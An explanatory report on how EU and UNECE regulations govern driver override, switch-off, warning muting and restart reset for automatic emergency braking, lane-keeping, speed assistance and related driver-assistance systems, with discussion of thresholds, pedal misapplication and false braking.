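# Driver override, switch-off and warning muting in driver-assistance systems: design rules and human factors

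## The systems and the four rules on driver control

Driver-assistance systems monitor the road, the vehicle or the driver and respond with a warning, braking or steering. The driver stays responsible for the driving. Because a system may brake for an obstacle that is not there, or warn about a speed limit that ended a kilometre back, lawmakers have written rules on how drivers may override these systems, turn them off or silence them. European Union law has the fullest set, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), commonly called the General Safety Regulation. It applies to cars, vans, buses, trucks and trailers, and manufacturers must meet it to obtain type approval, the official certification a vehicle model needs before it can be sold.

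### What the systems do

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) scans the path ahead with cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When it detects a likely collision, it usually warns the driver first, then brakes to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded British vehicle-safety centre, estimates that AEB reduces rear-end collisions between cars by around 50% and collisions with pedestrians by around 30%, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation*.

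Lane departure warning alerts the driver with a sound, light or vibration when the vehicle drifts out of its lane, but does not steer the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on Emergency Lane Keeping System (ELKS)* (2024) describes emergency lane-keeping (ELK) as a lane departure warning combined with a function that corrects the car's direction. ELK is meant for dangerous departures, such as running off the road edge or crossing into the path of an oncoming car, where closing speeds are high.

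Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reads speed limits from road signs with a camera, takes them from map data, or does both. Every ISA system has to display the limit. Under the technical rules published by the Council of the EU, it must also either warn a driver who exceeds the limit or try to hold the car's speed at or below it, and the manufacturer chooses which. Most manufacturers have chosen the warning, typically a chime and a flashing speed-limit symbol, though a few use a haptic warning, felt through the accelerator pedal. The version of the rules on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, distinguishes the "applicable" limit, which is the legal one, from the "perceived" limit, which is the one the system has worked out. ISA acts on the perceived limit, so when the two differ, the driver gets a false alarm, or no alarm when there should be one. The driver remains liable for speeding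 in both cases.

Driver monitoring covers two legally distinct systems. Drowsiness and attention warning assesses the driver's alertness, while advanced driver distraction warning alerts a driver whose attention has left the traffic. Both give warnings without taking control of the car. Thatcham describes the drowsiness system as a camera that follows the driver's gaze and eyelids, but the legal definition refers only to "vehicle systems analysis", which could also include a system that infers drowsiness from steering. According to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*, the cabin camera is the most debated part of the newest rules, with safety researchers welcoming it and privacy advocates wary of it.

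All of these systems respond to particular events, whereas assisted driving intervenes continuously. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which keeps steering the car towards the middle of its lane. The driver has to supervise throughout, and the system also gives warnings, for instance when the driver stops paying attention. Unlike the other systems, it is optional, and EU law regulates it only in vehicles that have it.

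### Override, switch-off, muting and restart reset

Drivers, manuals and news reports tend to use "turning it off" for several different things. An example from roadworks illustrates the differences. Suppose a road crew has shifted a lane to the left and painted temporary yellow lines without removing the old white ones. A driver correctly follows the yellow lines. The car's ELK system has locked on to a white line, so it classifies the move as a drift towards oncoming traffic, beeps, and steers right, towards the cones.

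The driver can hold the wheel firmly and keep the car on the yellow course. This is called an override, because the driver overrules the system at that moment while the system stays on. The same thing may happen again a hundred metres later, at the next leftover line.

The driver can instead disable ELK through a button or a menu, which is a switch-off. The car then passes the remaining white lines without a beep or a tug at the wheel. It will also do nothing if the driver falls asleep an hour later and drifts across a clear marking.

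Muting silences only the beep. The steering correction and any dashboard light continue as before, so the driver still has to override every mistaken correction in the roadworks.

ELK comes back on by itself when the driver next activates the master control switch (the ignition or start button, which brings a parked car's electronics into normal operation). Starting the car triggers the reset, not reaching the end of the roadworks. A driver who switches off to refuel halfway through the roadworks therefore gets the mistaken corrections back early, and one who drives for four hours without stopping has no lane-keeping for the rest of that journey unless they remember to turn it back on.

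### What the law requires

Article 7(4) of the General Safety Regulation applies to AEB and ELK in cars and vans. It has four conditions:

1. Drivers can switch the systems off only one at a time, and only by a sequence of actions.
2. The systems are in normal operation again at each activation of the master control switch.
3. Drivers can easily mute the audible warnings, and muting leaves all other functions working.
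4. Drivers can override the systems.

The rules require muting to be easy but switching off to take several steps, and they forbid a single button that switches everything off at once. A driver annoyed by the beeping can therefore easily silence it while keeping the braking and steering, but has to do more to switch those off. Read literally, the word "only" in the first condition restricts how a switch-off may work without obliging manufacturers to offer one, whereas the conditions on muting and override clearly entitle the driver to both.

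Article 9(4) repeats the four conditions for buses and trucks, where they cover AEB, lane departure warning, and the systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists close to the front or kerb side of the vehicle. The conditions fit lane departure warning a little awkwardly, because it does not steer the vehicle. A truck driver can disregard the warning but has nothing to override in the ordinary sense.

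ISA falls under Article 6(2), which is looser. Drivers must be able to switch the system off, but the article doesn't require a sequence of actions or limit them to one system at a time, so a manufacturer may make ISA much quicker to switch off than AEB. The restart reset applies in full. Instead of a right to override, the article requires that ISA not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has described ISA as a system that "prompts and encourages" drivers to slow down while they keep full control of their speed. Article 6(2) contains no muting condition, perhaps because in a car whose ISA only warns, the sound is a large part of what the system does.

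The framework law sets no terms for switching off, muting or overriding driver monitoring. Under Article 6(3), the system must not retain data beyond its purpose or pass it to third parties, and one lapse by the driver should not set off the drowsiness and distraction warnings separately. The law is stricter about event data recorders, which store a car's speed, braking and similar data around the moment of a crash. Under Article 6(4), these "cannot be deactivated".

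### The reasons behind the conditions

EU laws open with recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding by themselves. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council gave false warnings as the reason for an ISA off switch. They listed bad weather, misleading, defective or missing signs, and conflicting temporary markings in construction zones as possible causes. They wrote that a driver who gets false warnings should be able to switch ISA off for as long as necessary, switch it back on easily, and always know whether it is on.

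Under the recital on AEB and ELK, a system that cannot work fully because of poor road infrastructure should deactivate itself and inform the driver. If it does not deactivate itself, the driver should be able to switch it off manually. The deactivation should last only as long as the problem does. Article 7(4) omits that time limit and relies on the restart reset, which is much cruder. A driver who switches the system off at roadworks and then drives for four hours on the motorway without restarting the car could have it off the whole way.

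The recital gives a separate reason for allowing override: the system's action could sometimes lead to greater risk or harm than not intervening, and the driver should be in control "at all times". It qualifies this by adding that a system could also recognise that a driver is incapacitated, for instance after a heart attack, and that it needs to intervene to keep the accident from being worse. A slumped driver pressing on a pedal or the wheel can look much like a deliberate override, and the recital does not explain how to distinguish the two.

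According to a more general recital, the systems can save more lives "if they are designed to be convenient for users", and manufacturers should explain the systems' limits in clear language in the user instructions. The legislators offered no evidence there for the claim about convenience, which is roughly that drivers will keep a system if it suits them and get rid of it otherwise. Research can test that claim. Convenience may also conflict with another recital, under which every driver, including elderly and disabled people, should easily perceive the warnings, because a chime loud enough for someone with poor hearing will be too loud for many others.

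### Who makes the rules

In the General Safety Regulation, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decided which systems vehicles must have and on what broad conditions, and left the technical requirements and tests to the Commission. The Commission sets these for ISA and driver monitoring in delegated acts, which enter into force only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within a set period, normally two months. It sets them for ELK in implementing acts, which go through a committee of the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) contains the ELK specifications.

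Much of the detail comes from outside the EU's institutions. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum in which governments, many of them from other continents, agree common vehicle regulations. Type approval under the UN regulations that the EU has listed counts as EU type approval. UN Regulation No 152 covers AEB in cars and vans, No 131 covers AEB in buses and trucks, and No 130 covers lane departure warning in those heavier vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers assisted driving. Although a single article governs switching off both AEB and ELK in a European car, the detailed provisions for AEB come from UNECE, while those for ELK originated in the EU. In 2024 Australia proposed turning the EU's ELK rules into a UN regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs records that one based on them entered into force on 11 January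 2026.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, issues these standards. In 2024 it adopted Standard No. 127, which covers AEB in light vehicles.

Rating programmes have no legal force, but most manufacturers want to score well in them. Euro NCAP, the best-known European one, crash-tests new cars, scores their assistance systems and publishes star ratings that buyers use. Thatcham reported in 2024 that 92% of new vehicles sold in the UK already had AEB at the level the EU was about to require, and attributed this to ratings such as Euro NCAP's. Britain had not adopted the EU regulation at that time, but Thatcham expected many cars sold there to have EU-specification software anyway,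 because a separate British version would cost manufacturers more. Those cars would then also follow the EU's conditions on switching systems off.

### When the EU rules apply

Each requirement has two dates. From the first, authorities refuse type approval to new vehicle types that lack the system. From the second, usually two years later, they refuse to register any new vehicle without it, including models approved earlier. For cars and vans the dates are these:

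| System | New vehicle types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| AEB for vehicles and obstacles ahead | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| ELK | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| ELK in vehicles with hydraulic power steering | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| ISA | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Drowsiness and attention warning | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| AEB for pedestrians and cyclists | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
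| Distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

Most buyers first encountered the restart reset in July 2024, because every new car and van had to have ISA, lane-keeping and automatic braking, among other systems, from that month (The Sofia Globe, *EU’s new rules on vehicle safety to come into effect*, 2024). Many older cars could already read speed-limit signs, but the rules did not require the function to turn back on at each start. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) explains that the July 2026 group came later because manufacturers needed more time for technically harder systems. Vehicles with hydraulic power steering had to have lane departure warning during their extra two years. No one has to retrofit a car built before these dates.

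The conditions could still change. The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on how the systems perform, including their convenience for users and the error rate of ISA in real driving, and may propose amendments. A separate revision of EU vehicle rules passed three parliamentary committees in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) mentions child-presence detection and emergency door handles among the revision's contents, but doesn't mention switching systems off or muting them.

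### Protection against irritation

The Commission estimates that the whole General Safety Regulation could prevent over 25,000 deaths and at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport. Those figures include the effect of measures that drivers cannot disable, such as stronger crash protection. The benefit from AEB, ELK, ISA and driver monitoring depends on those systems being on when they are needed. If they are easy to switch off, some drivers will do so after one bad experience at a roadworks and lose the protection for the rest of the trip.

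Making a system hard to switch off also has drawbacks. Drivers who would have switched it off must either sit through wrong or needless warnings or go through the same menu every time they start the car. A driver who hears a dozen pointless chimes on the way to work may pay less attention to a later warning that matters.

This conflict is probably much sharper for some systems than for others. Thatcham says that AEB hardly ever acts by mistake and that drivers barely notice it, so few people should have a reason to look for its off switch. Thatcham does acknowledge drivers' concerns that ELK interferes with their driving. ISA can sound many times in one journey, and it depends on signs and maps that are sometimes wrong. Yet AEB and ELK share the same four conditions, and ISA, the most likely of the three to annoy drivers, has the loosest rule on switching off. The legislators may have meant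 this as a concession to drivers, since the recital on ISA devotes so much space to false warnings. Muting is their compromise for AEB and ELK, and it can help only to the extent that the sound bothers drivers, rather than the tug at the wheel.

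## Overriding a system while it is acting

Driver-assistance software has to treat some readings of steering-wheel force, pedal position and indicator use as the driver overriding it, because the car cannot sense what the driver intends.

If a light touch is enough to override a system, a driver who flinches, or who knocks the wheel while reaching for a phone, can cancel an intervention that was about to prevent a crash. Requiring more force makes this less likely, but a driver who has correctly seen that the road is clear then has to work harder to stop the car braking with a lorry behind it. The rules for AEB, ELK, ISA and assisted driving balance these risks quite differently.

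### Automatic emergency braking

Clause 5.3 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires AEB to let the driver interrupt both the collision warning and the braking. The driver can do this by "any positive action" that "indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency situation". The clause's two examples are kick-down (pressing the accelerator all the way to the floor) and operating the indicator. The regulation's introduction adds steering.

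The clause sets no figure for pedal travel, steering angle or force. Each manufacturer lists the actions its system accepts and gives the list to the technical service, the test house that examines the vehicle for the approval authority. The technical service attaches the list to the test report. Two cars can therefore respond differently to the same movement and both comply. The approach is widespread. ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard based on No. 152, repeats the introduction's examples of steering and kick-down, as does the EUR-Lex version of UN Regulation No. 131 for buses and trucks.

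Pressing the brake is not among the examples, presumably because it does not oppose the system's braking. A driver can also meet the awareness criterion and still make the wrong decision. For example, a driver who accelerates hard to get through a closing gap is aware of the emergency, but may cancel the braking that would have prevented the crash.

Whether a driver can override AEB depends mostly on how much time there is. When the car is closing on a vehicle too fast for AEB to avoid the collision entirely, UNECE requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, provided the system can anticipate the collision that early. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, which slows the car by 18 km/h every second.

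Suppose the system brakes at 50 km/h for a pedestrian who isn't there. If the driver takes one second to realise this and fully press the accelerator, the car will have slowed to about 32 km/h. Without an override, it would stop in just under three seconds. The driver can therefore shorten a false braking but can hardly prevent it, and the override may come too late to avoid a rear-end collision if another car is following closely. This is probably why the regulation also requires manufacturers to design AEB to avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision.

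Clause 5.3 doesn't specify how soon the system must be ready to brake again after an interruption. If a driver overrides AEB braking for a phantom obstacle and a real one appears two seconds later, whether the system brakes again depends on the manufacturer's design.

### Emergency lane-keeping

The European Commission's ELK rules cap the steering effort needed to override a correction at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object. Most adults can manage that with one hand, though it is a noticeable pull. Some ELK systems turn the car by braking individual wheels instead of acting on the steering. The driver must be able to override these with no more than 25 degrees of steering input.

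A further condition is that "significant loss of steering support once overridden shall not happen suddenly." If the resistance disappeared suddenly, a driver pushing against the correction could make the car swerve.

In the approval test, a driver takes the car along a flat, dry road with solid lines on both sides, lets it head out of the lane until ELK corrects it, and then steers against the correction. The testers record the force and the steering input. The car passes if both stay within the limits and the support does not drop abruptly. Manufacturers must also show, usually with documents, that the car meets these requirements over the rest of the system's operating range.

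These limits are all maximums. The regulation sets no minimum force, and the main performance test doesn't impose one either, because the driver applies no force to the wheel during it, for example by letting go. In that test, at 72 km/h, the car must keep its tyre from crossing the line by more than 30 centimetres. A system that could be overridden by the lightest touch could probably pass both tests. This is a weakness because drowsy or distracted drivers often still have a hand on the wheel. The safeguard is a document review, for which the manufacturer has to describe how the software recognises an intended manoeuvre and suppresses ELK, with limit values where possible. The technical service checks that unintended drifting of the kind in the tests will not suppress it.

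That recognition of intent should spare drivers many overrides. The Commission requires systems to minimise warnings and corrections when drivers leave the lane on purpose. At dashed lines, it requires ELK only to warn, not to correct the steering, because drivers may legally cross them and current technology struggles to tell whether a crossing is intentional. ELK must correct the steering at solid lines, so the leftover white lines in the roadworks example are a particular nuisance if they are solid.

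ELK also uses steering input as evidence that someone is driving. If the system corrects the car twice within 180 seconds and the driver doesn't steer during the intervention, it must sound an alarm. From the third correction, each alarm must last at least ten seconds longer than the one before. These repeated corrections set off the alarm if the driver has fallen asleep, but not if the driver is holding a steady course against them in the roadworks. A single correction lasting more than ten seconds also triggers an alarm, unless the driver's actions show an intention to leave the lane.

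The override clause sets no pause before the next correction. ELK can act again as soon as it detects another departure.

### Intelligent speed assistance

An ISA chime, like a lane departure warning, gives the driver nothing to override. ISA that works through the accelerator is closer to an intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires a pedal that warns only by pushing back to start doing so within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the perceived limit, and to stop after at most 20 seconds, even if the driver is still speeding. The driver can press through the resistance until it stops.

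The override rules apply to the version that limits the car's speed, which must begin to act within 1.5 seconds by reducing engine power. In cars and vans it may also use the brakes, but the deceleration must not exceed 3 metres per second squared. The driver overrides it by a positive action such as pressing the accelerator "harder or deeper". The Commission prohibited designs in which only a kick-down works. Drivers may choose a firmer setting that requires a kick-down, but manufacturers can't impose it.

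The speed limiter then stays suspended until one of four things happens:

- the car's speed falls to the perceived limit or below it;
- the driver releases the accelerator completely for more than six seconds;
- an endurance brake comes on, such as the retarder that slows heavy vehicles on long descents;
- the perceived limit changes to a lower value.

These conditions handle a misread sign fairly well. For example, a car is doing 125 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 when its camera reads an 80 sign meant for the exit, and the engine loses power. The driver presses the accelerator further, and the limiter stays overridden until the error ends, unless the driver coasts for more than six seconds. If coasting reactivates the limiter, it must not slow the car abruptly. Once the system reads 130 again, the car is under the limit, and normal operation returns without the driver noticing.

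They also stop an override from carrying over to a stricter limit. If a driver speeds up to 105 km/h to overtake on a 90 km/h road and then reaches a village with a 50 km/h limit, the lower limit ends the suspension, and the driver has to override the system again to keep speeding.

*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), says that cars with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) that cuts engine power at the speed limit but lets the driver push past it have been on sale since 2015. ETSC, which campaigns for stricter vehicle safety rules, considers this the most effective and best-liked kind of ISA. In its response to the draft rules, ETSC asked that switching ISA off require a sequence of actions, partly to make the difference between switching off and a temporary override clearer to drivers. The final rules don't require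 this. That seems like a missed opportunity, because drivers of cars with speed-limiting ISA can get past a wrong limit by pressing the pedal harder, without switching the system off.

The European Commission should now be able to estimate how often drivers override ISA in ordinary traffic, because it required manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance in which drivers observe the speed limit the system detects and the share in which they override it. Approval authorities had to pass on combined figures on 7 July 2024 and at least every six months for two years afterwards.

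Such data cover far more driving than a field trial could, but they are crude. The override figures do not have to be broken down by type of road or driver, or by whether the car chimes, pushes back on the accelerator pedal or limits speed. They are also based on the limit the car detects, so a driver who rightly ignores a misread sign is counted the same as one who speeds past a school. A high override rate could mean that drivers resist ISA or that ISA often gets the limit wrong. Telling which would require a record of the legal limit on the same stretch of road.

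### Assisted driving

Because assisted driving works continuously, the rules have to specify what happens to it during and after an override. UNECE Regulation No 171 sets a separate rule for each control.

Steering overrides the lane centring, and the effort required must not exceed 50 newtons. The system may stay active while the driver steers, provided that "priority is given to the driver input", and may allow small corrections, for example to avoid a pothole. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control if the driver requests more acceleration than the system does. When the driver eases off, the system resumes automatically and returns to its current maximum speed. Pressing the brake also overrides the speed control if it slows the car more than the system does, but the system must not resume afterwards until the driver takes a separate action.

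Suppose a driver on a motorway has set the speed to 110 km/h, accelerates to 120 to pass a truck, and then releases the accelerator. The car returns to 110 by itself. If the driver then brakes hard for a van that cuts in, the car does not speed up again by itself once the van has gone. The difference is sensible because a driver who accelerates usually wants a brief exception, while one who brakes may have seen something the system did not detect. However, drivers have to remember which pedal they last used, and know that braking overrides only the speed control and may leave the steering assistance running.

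Under UNECE rules, if AEB brings the car to a standstill during assisted driving, the system may not set off again without input from the driver. The system also may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country. If the driver accelerates past that limit, the manufacturer must make sure the transition is controllable, for instance by keeping the steering assistance on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

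Lane centring can also be approved under the older steering rules, UN Regulation No. 79, which likewise let the driver override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. In that regulation, UNECE applies the 50-newton limit to the emergency steering function, which steers the car briefly to avoid a collision. A driver should therefore never need more than 50 newtons to override the steering, whether the car is avoiding a crash, correcting a drift or following its lane.

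### What the thresholds favour

| System | Driver's input | Threshold | When the system can act again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Kick-down, indicator, steering or another listed action | No figure; the manufacturer lists the actions | Override clause sets no time |
| ELK acting on the steering | Steering against the correction | 50 N at most | Override clause sets no time |
| ELK braking individual wheels | Steering against the correction | 25 degrees at most | Override clause sets no time |
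| ISA limiting speed | Accelerator | Must not require kick-down | At or below the limit, after a long release of the pedal, after use of an endurance brake, or at a lower limit |
| Assisted driving, steering | Steering wheel | 50 N at most | May remain active throughout |
| Assisted driving, speed | Accelerator | More acceleration than the system's | Automatically |
| Assisted driving, speed | Brake | More deceleration than the system's | After a separate action by the driver |

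The thresholds roughly follow the harm that an accidental override could do. If a driver overrides ISA by pressing the accelerator harder than intended, the car exceeds the limit for a few seconds, so a low threshold does little harm. If a driver overrides AEB by accident, the car may hit someone, so it makes sense that the standard example of an AEB override is the most forceful action a driver can take with the accelerator.

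Effort is only a rough guide to intention, though. Using the indicator takes almost no force, but it is good evidence that a driver closing on a slower car plans to overtake, because drivers rarely signal in a panic. Flooring the accelerator takes much more force but is weaker evidence of intention, because a panicking driver may mistake it for the brake.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

In a typical case of pedal misapplication, a driver rolling into a parking space means to brake but presses the accelerator. The car surges, and the driver, thinking it is the brake, presses harder. A system cannot distinguish this from a deliberate kick-down by the pedal input alone.

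Regulation No. 152 allows AEB to treat such a press of the accelerator as a sign that the driver understands the situation, and to let the driver override it. UN Regulation No. 175, on acceleration control for pedal error, assumes the opposite. It entered into force on 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record. A UNECE press release, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), describes a system that detects an object in front of or behind the car and then prevents sudden acceleration.

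According to the press release, Japan proposed the regulation because older drivers there are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. It originally covered only passenger cars with automatic transmission, in which the error is more common in crash data from Japan and Britain. Drivers of manual cars also have a clutch pedal to press, which probably gives them some protection.

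The two rules can coexist mainly because they apply in different situations. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* explains that pedal-error control deals with abnormal acceleration from low speed. Amendments adopted in 2025 extended it to cars already creeping. AEB is required to work only at 10 km/h and above for vehicles ahead, and at 20 km/h and above for pedestrians. A driver stopped a metre from a wall has no good reason to accelerate hard towards it, so a mistake is the likelier explanation, whereas a driver travelling at 50 km/h behind a slower car may well be about to overtake.

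A driver already moving at 30 or 40 km/h may see a pedestrian and stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake. AEB may detect the pedestrian and start braking, but the mistaken kick-down can then cancel it. Clause 5.3 requires an overriding action to indicate that the driver is aware, but it doesn't oblige manufacturers to accept kick-down as one of those actions. They could perhaps accept it only together with steering, or ignore it if it begins after the warning. But every such condition makes the override slower or more complicated for a driver whose car is braking unnecessarily.

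The pedal-error rule seems to cover few real crashes, even among those caused by pedal misapplication. In November 2025 Canada presented 14 such collisions to the group preparing a global version of the regulation. Only a few of them would have triggered a system built to No. 175, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent, and the report doesn't describe how Canada chose them. Because of these cases, the group planned more research for 2026 with the aim of broadening the conditions under which the system intervenes.

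If the conditions were broader, the system could mistake deliberate acceleration for a slip of the foot, for example when a driver pulls out of a side road and needs full power to clear an approaching truck. Tests with drivers may provide evidence on where to set the limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists, for March 2026, a scenario for a driving-simulator experiment from the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, and a paper on Transport Canada's own testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records that Germany has separately proposed work on AEB in connection with pedal-error control. The same officials would then consider the conflict between the two rules.

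### When the car brakes for nothing

The need for an easy override depends on how often cars intervene without cause. France raised this problem in the UNECE working party on automated and connected vehicles in September 2025, citing a fatal crash in Paris and media reports of false braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative said the country's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' representative replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. He or she also pointed out that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause.

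The doubt about the Paris crash is reasonable. The 2020 text of Regulation No. 152 does not require AEB to work above 60 km/h, and a single crash at more than twice that speed is weak evidence about the override rules. The remark about the accelerator is less reassuring. It is true of many cars, but the override helps only if drivers know to accelerate when their car brakes unexpectedly and can do so within a second or two. Someone who has never experienced false braking may well freeze, or may brake too, assuming the car has detected something. Since each manufacturer chooses its own list of override actions, knowledge from one car may not apply to the next.

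Heavy vehicles have had similar problems. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* reported that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks after drivers complained that the brakes came on with no obstacle in the road. Some complaints described braking without warning, which would leave the driver unable to override the system until the truck was already slowing.

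Complaints show that false braking happens, but not how often per kilometre, and they rarely include whether the driver tried to override the system or how long that took. A controlled experiment could measure drivers' override responses by triggering false braking in a simulator or on a test track and recording which control ordinary drivers use and how soon.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) addresses a different problem, which arises with recordings from real traffic. Engineers often replay recorded drives through AEB software to see where it would have braked. In a full simulation they can run the same scene with and without the braking and check whether a crash follows, but a recording shows only one course of events, including whatever the driver did. If the driver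 braked or swerved just after the point where the software would have acted, the absence of a crash doesn't prove that the activation was false. The paper proposes an objective method of classifying such activations. Without one, a manufacturer may count justified braking as an error and make the system less sensitive, or count false braking as justified and leave drivers to override it.

The working party agreed to hold a workshop on the available data in January 2026. That month it also approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for an informal group to revise Regulation No. 152, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026). One useful change would be a short list of actions that interrupt AEB in every car, so that drivers could learn it once. Deciding whether to include kick-down is hard because the drivers it helps most press the accelerator in the same way as those it endangers most.

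## Switching a system off and its return at the next start

An override usually lasts a few seconds, but a switch-off lasts until the driver turns the system on again or restarts the car, which may be hours later. A driver who has had to steer against ELK at five leftover white lines in the same roadworks may well prefer to switch it off. EU and UN rules govern how many actions it takes to switch a system off, how fast the car may be going at the time, what the dashboard has to show, and when the system comes back on.

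### Two deliberate actions

The General Safety Regulation doesn't define "a sequence of actions", but the technical rules for cars and vans set a minimum of two. UNECE has required at least two deliberate actions to switch off AEB since Regulation No. 152 took effect in 2020. The European Commission set the same minimum for ELK, such as pressing and holding a button, or selecting a menu option and confirming it.

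Pressing and holding a button therefore counts as two actions, even though the driver touches it only once. The two-action requirement prevents a driver from switching off ELK by brushing against the dashboard, but anyone who wants the system off can do it in a few seconds. If the control is three levels down in a touchscreen menu, the manufacturer chose to put it there, because the Commission would also accept one clearly marked button.

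Neither set of rules caps the number of steps, so switching a system off may take two seconds in one car and twenty in another, and both comply. For AEB, the control must also meet UN Regulation No. 121, which covers the location and marking of hand controls, so drivers should at least be able to recognise it.

The Commission's minimum applies to switching off "the full ELKS". The Commission also allows partial switch-off, such as disabling the steering correction while keeping the lane departure warning. Read on its own, the clause would let a driver do this with a single press. Article 7(4) of the General Safety Regulation makes no exception for partial switch-off, so an approval authority could still require a sequence of actions. Making partial switch-off easier would make some sense, since it would give a driver who dislikes only the steering correction a reason to keep the warning.

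The ISA rules set no minimum. ETSC wanted them to require a sequence of actions too, partly so that drivers would find the same procedure across all their systems. In a draft of the rules that ETSC marked up, the driver could switch the system off fully, or partially with the speed limit still on display. Article 6(2) of the adopted rules likewise allows the car to keep showing the limit. If the manufacturer offers that option, a driver who switches the system off because of the chime can still check the limit.

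### One system at a time

The requirement that systems be switched off "one at a time" rules out a control that disables AEB and ELK together. It is presumably meant to keep drivers who are irritated by one system from losing another. Drivers complain about lane-keeping much more than about automatic braking, and with a shared off switch many of them would lose automatic braking too.

The condition covers only the systems in the same article, which do not include ISA or driver monitoring. The framework law would therefore allow one control for both ISA and the distraction warning, although Euro NCAP does not accept single-press switch-off for driver monitoring. Read literally, the law also seems to allow one control for ELK and ISA, as long as it takes two actions, because the condition applies only to ELK.

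Drivers sometimes switch off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, to get moving in deep snow or mud, where the wheels need to spin. In some cars this also disables AEB, so one press of the stability-control button could switch off AEB even though the AEB rules forbid doing so with a single press. UNECE closed this gap in the newest version of Regulation No. 152, which requires at least two deliberate actions to switch off stability control if doing so also disables AEB. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces this version in a draft for consultation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) records a proposal to add the same requirement to two earlier versions of the regulation.

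The ELK rules have no equivalent. The European Commission lists switching off stability control among the situations in which ELK may switch off automatically, and sets no minimum number of actions for this. A driver who switches off stability control to leave a snowy car park could therefore lose lane-keeping with one press and, in some cars, AEB with a second. Both stay off, even on a cleared road, until the driver remembers to switch stability control back on or restarts the car.

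### The clauses compared

| System | Minimum number of actions | Highest speed for switching off | Indicator while off | Automatic switch-off | Restart reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB in cars and vans (UN Regulation No. 152) | Two | 10 km/h | Constant light, which may be the yellow fault light | In situations the manufacturer lists | When the driver starts the powertrain, but not at automatic stop-start |
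| ELK in cars and vans (Regulation 2021/646) | Two, for the full system | No limit | Constant light, which may be the fault light | In situations the manufacturer lists | At each activation of the master control switch |
| ISA (Article 6(2)) | No minimum | No limit | Under the recital, the driver should always know whether it is on | No provision | At each activation of the master control switch |
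| AEB, lane departure warning and detection of pedestrians and cyclists in trucks and buses (Article 9(4)) | A sequence, without a number | No limit | No provision | No provision | At each activation of the master control switch |

The rows for ISA and for trucks and buses give the framework conditions. Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 adds the technical rules for ISA, and UN Regulations No. 131 and No. 130 contain most of those for trucks and buses. UNECE also lets small buses, and trucks and larger buses of up to 8 tonnes with hydraulic brakes, follow Regulation No. 152 instead, in which case the two-action minimum and the 10 km/h limit apply to them.

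That speed limit is the largest difference between AEB and ELK. A driver can switch AEB off only when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. If the car starts braking for shadows on a motorway, the driver has to put up with it, or keep overriding it, until the next stop. A driver can switch ELK off at any speed. This helps the driver in the roadworks, who discovers the problem at 80 km/h, but drivers may also look for the control while travelling that fast.

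The 10 km/h limit applies only at the moment of switching off. A driver who disables AEB on the driveway can then drive at 130 km/h without it. In 2017, when the UN working party on brakes was discussing automatic reactivation, Germany proposed that drivers be able to switch AEB off only below 30 km/h and that it switch back on automatically above that speed. The working party reacted positively and asked Germany and the carmakers' association for a revised proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

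The German idea suits drivers who need AEB off for manoeuvring, for instance in a crowded depot or among the branches on a farm track, because AEB would come back on automatically on the open road. It would not have helped a driver whose AEB brakes falsely at speed. Under the current Regulation No. 152, that driver can switch AEB off at the next stop, but it then stays off for the rest of the drive.

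Another weakness is that both UNECE and the Commission let manufacturers use the same constant dashboard light for "switched off" and "faulty". A driver who sees it after a restart can work out that something is broken, because a system that was only switched off would have come back on. But a driver who switches ELK off at every start will see the light on every journey, and could easily fail to notice when it comes on because of a failed camera.

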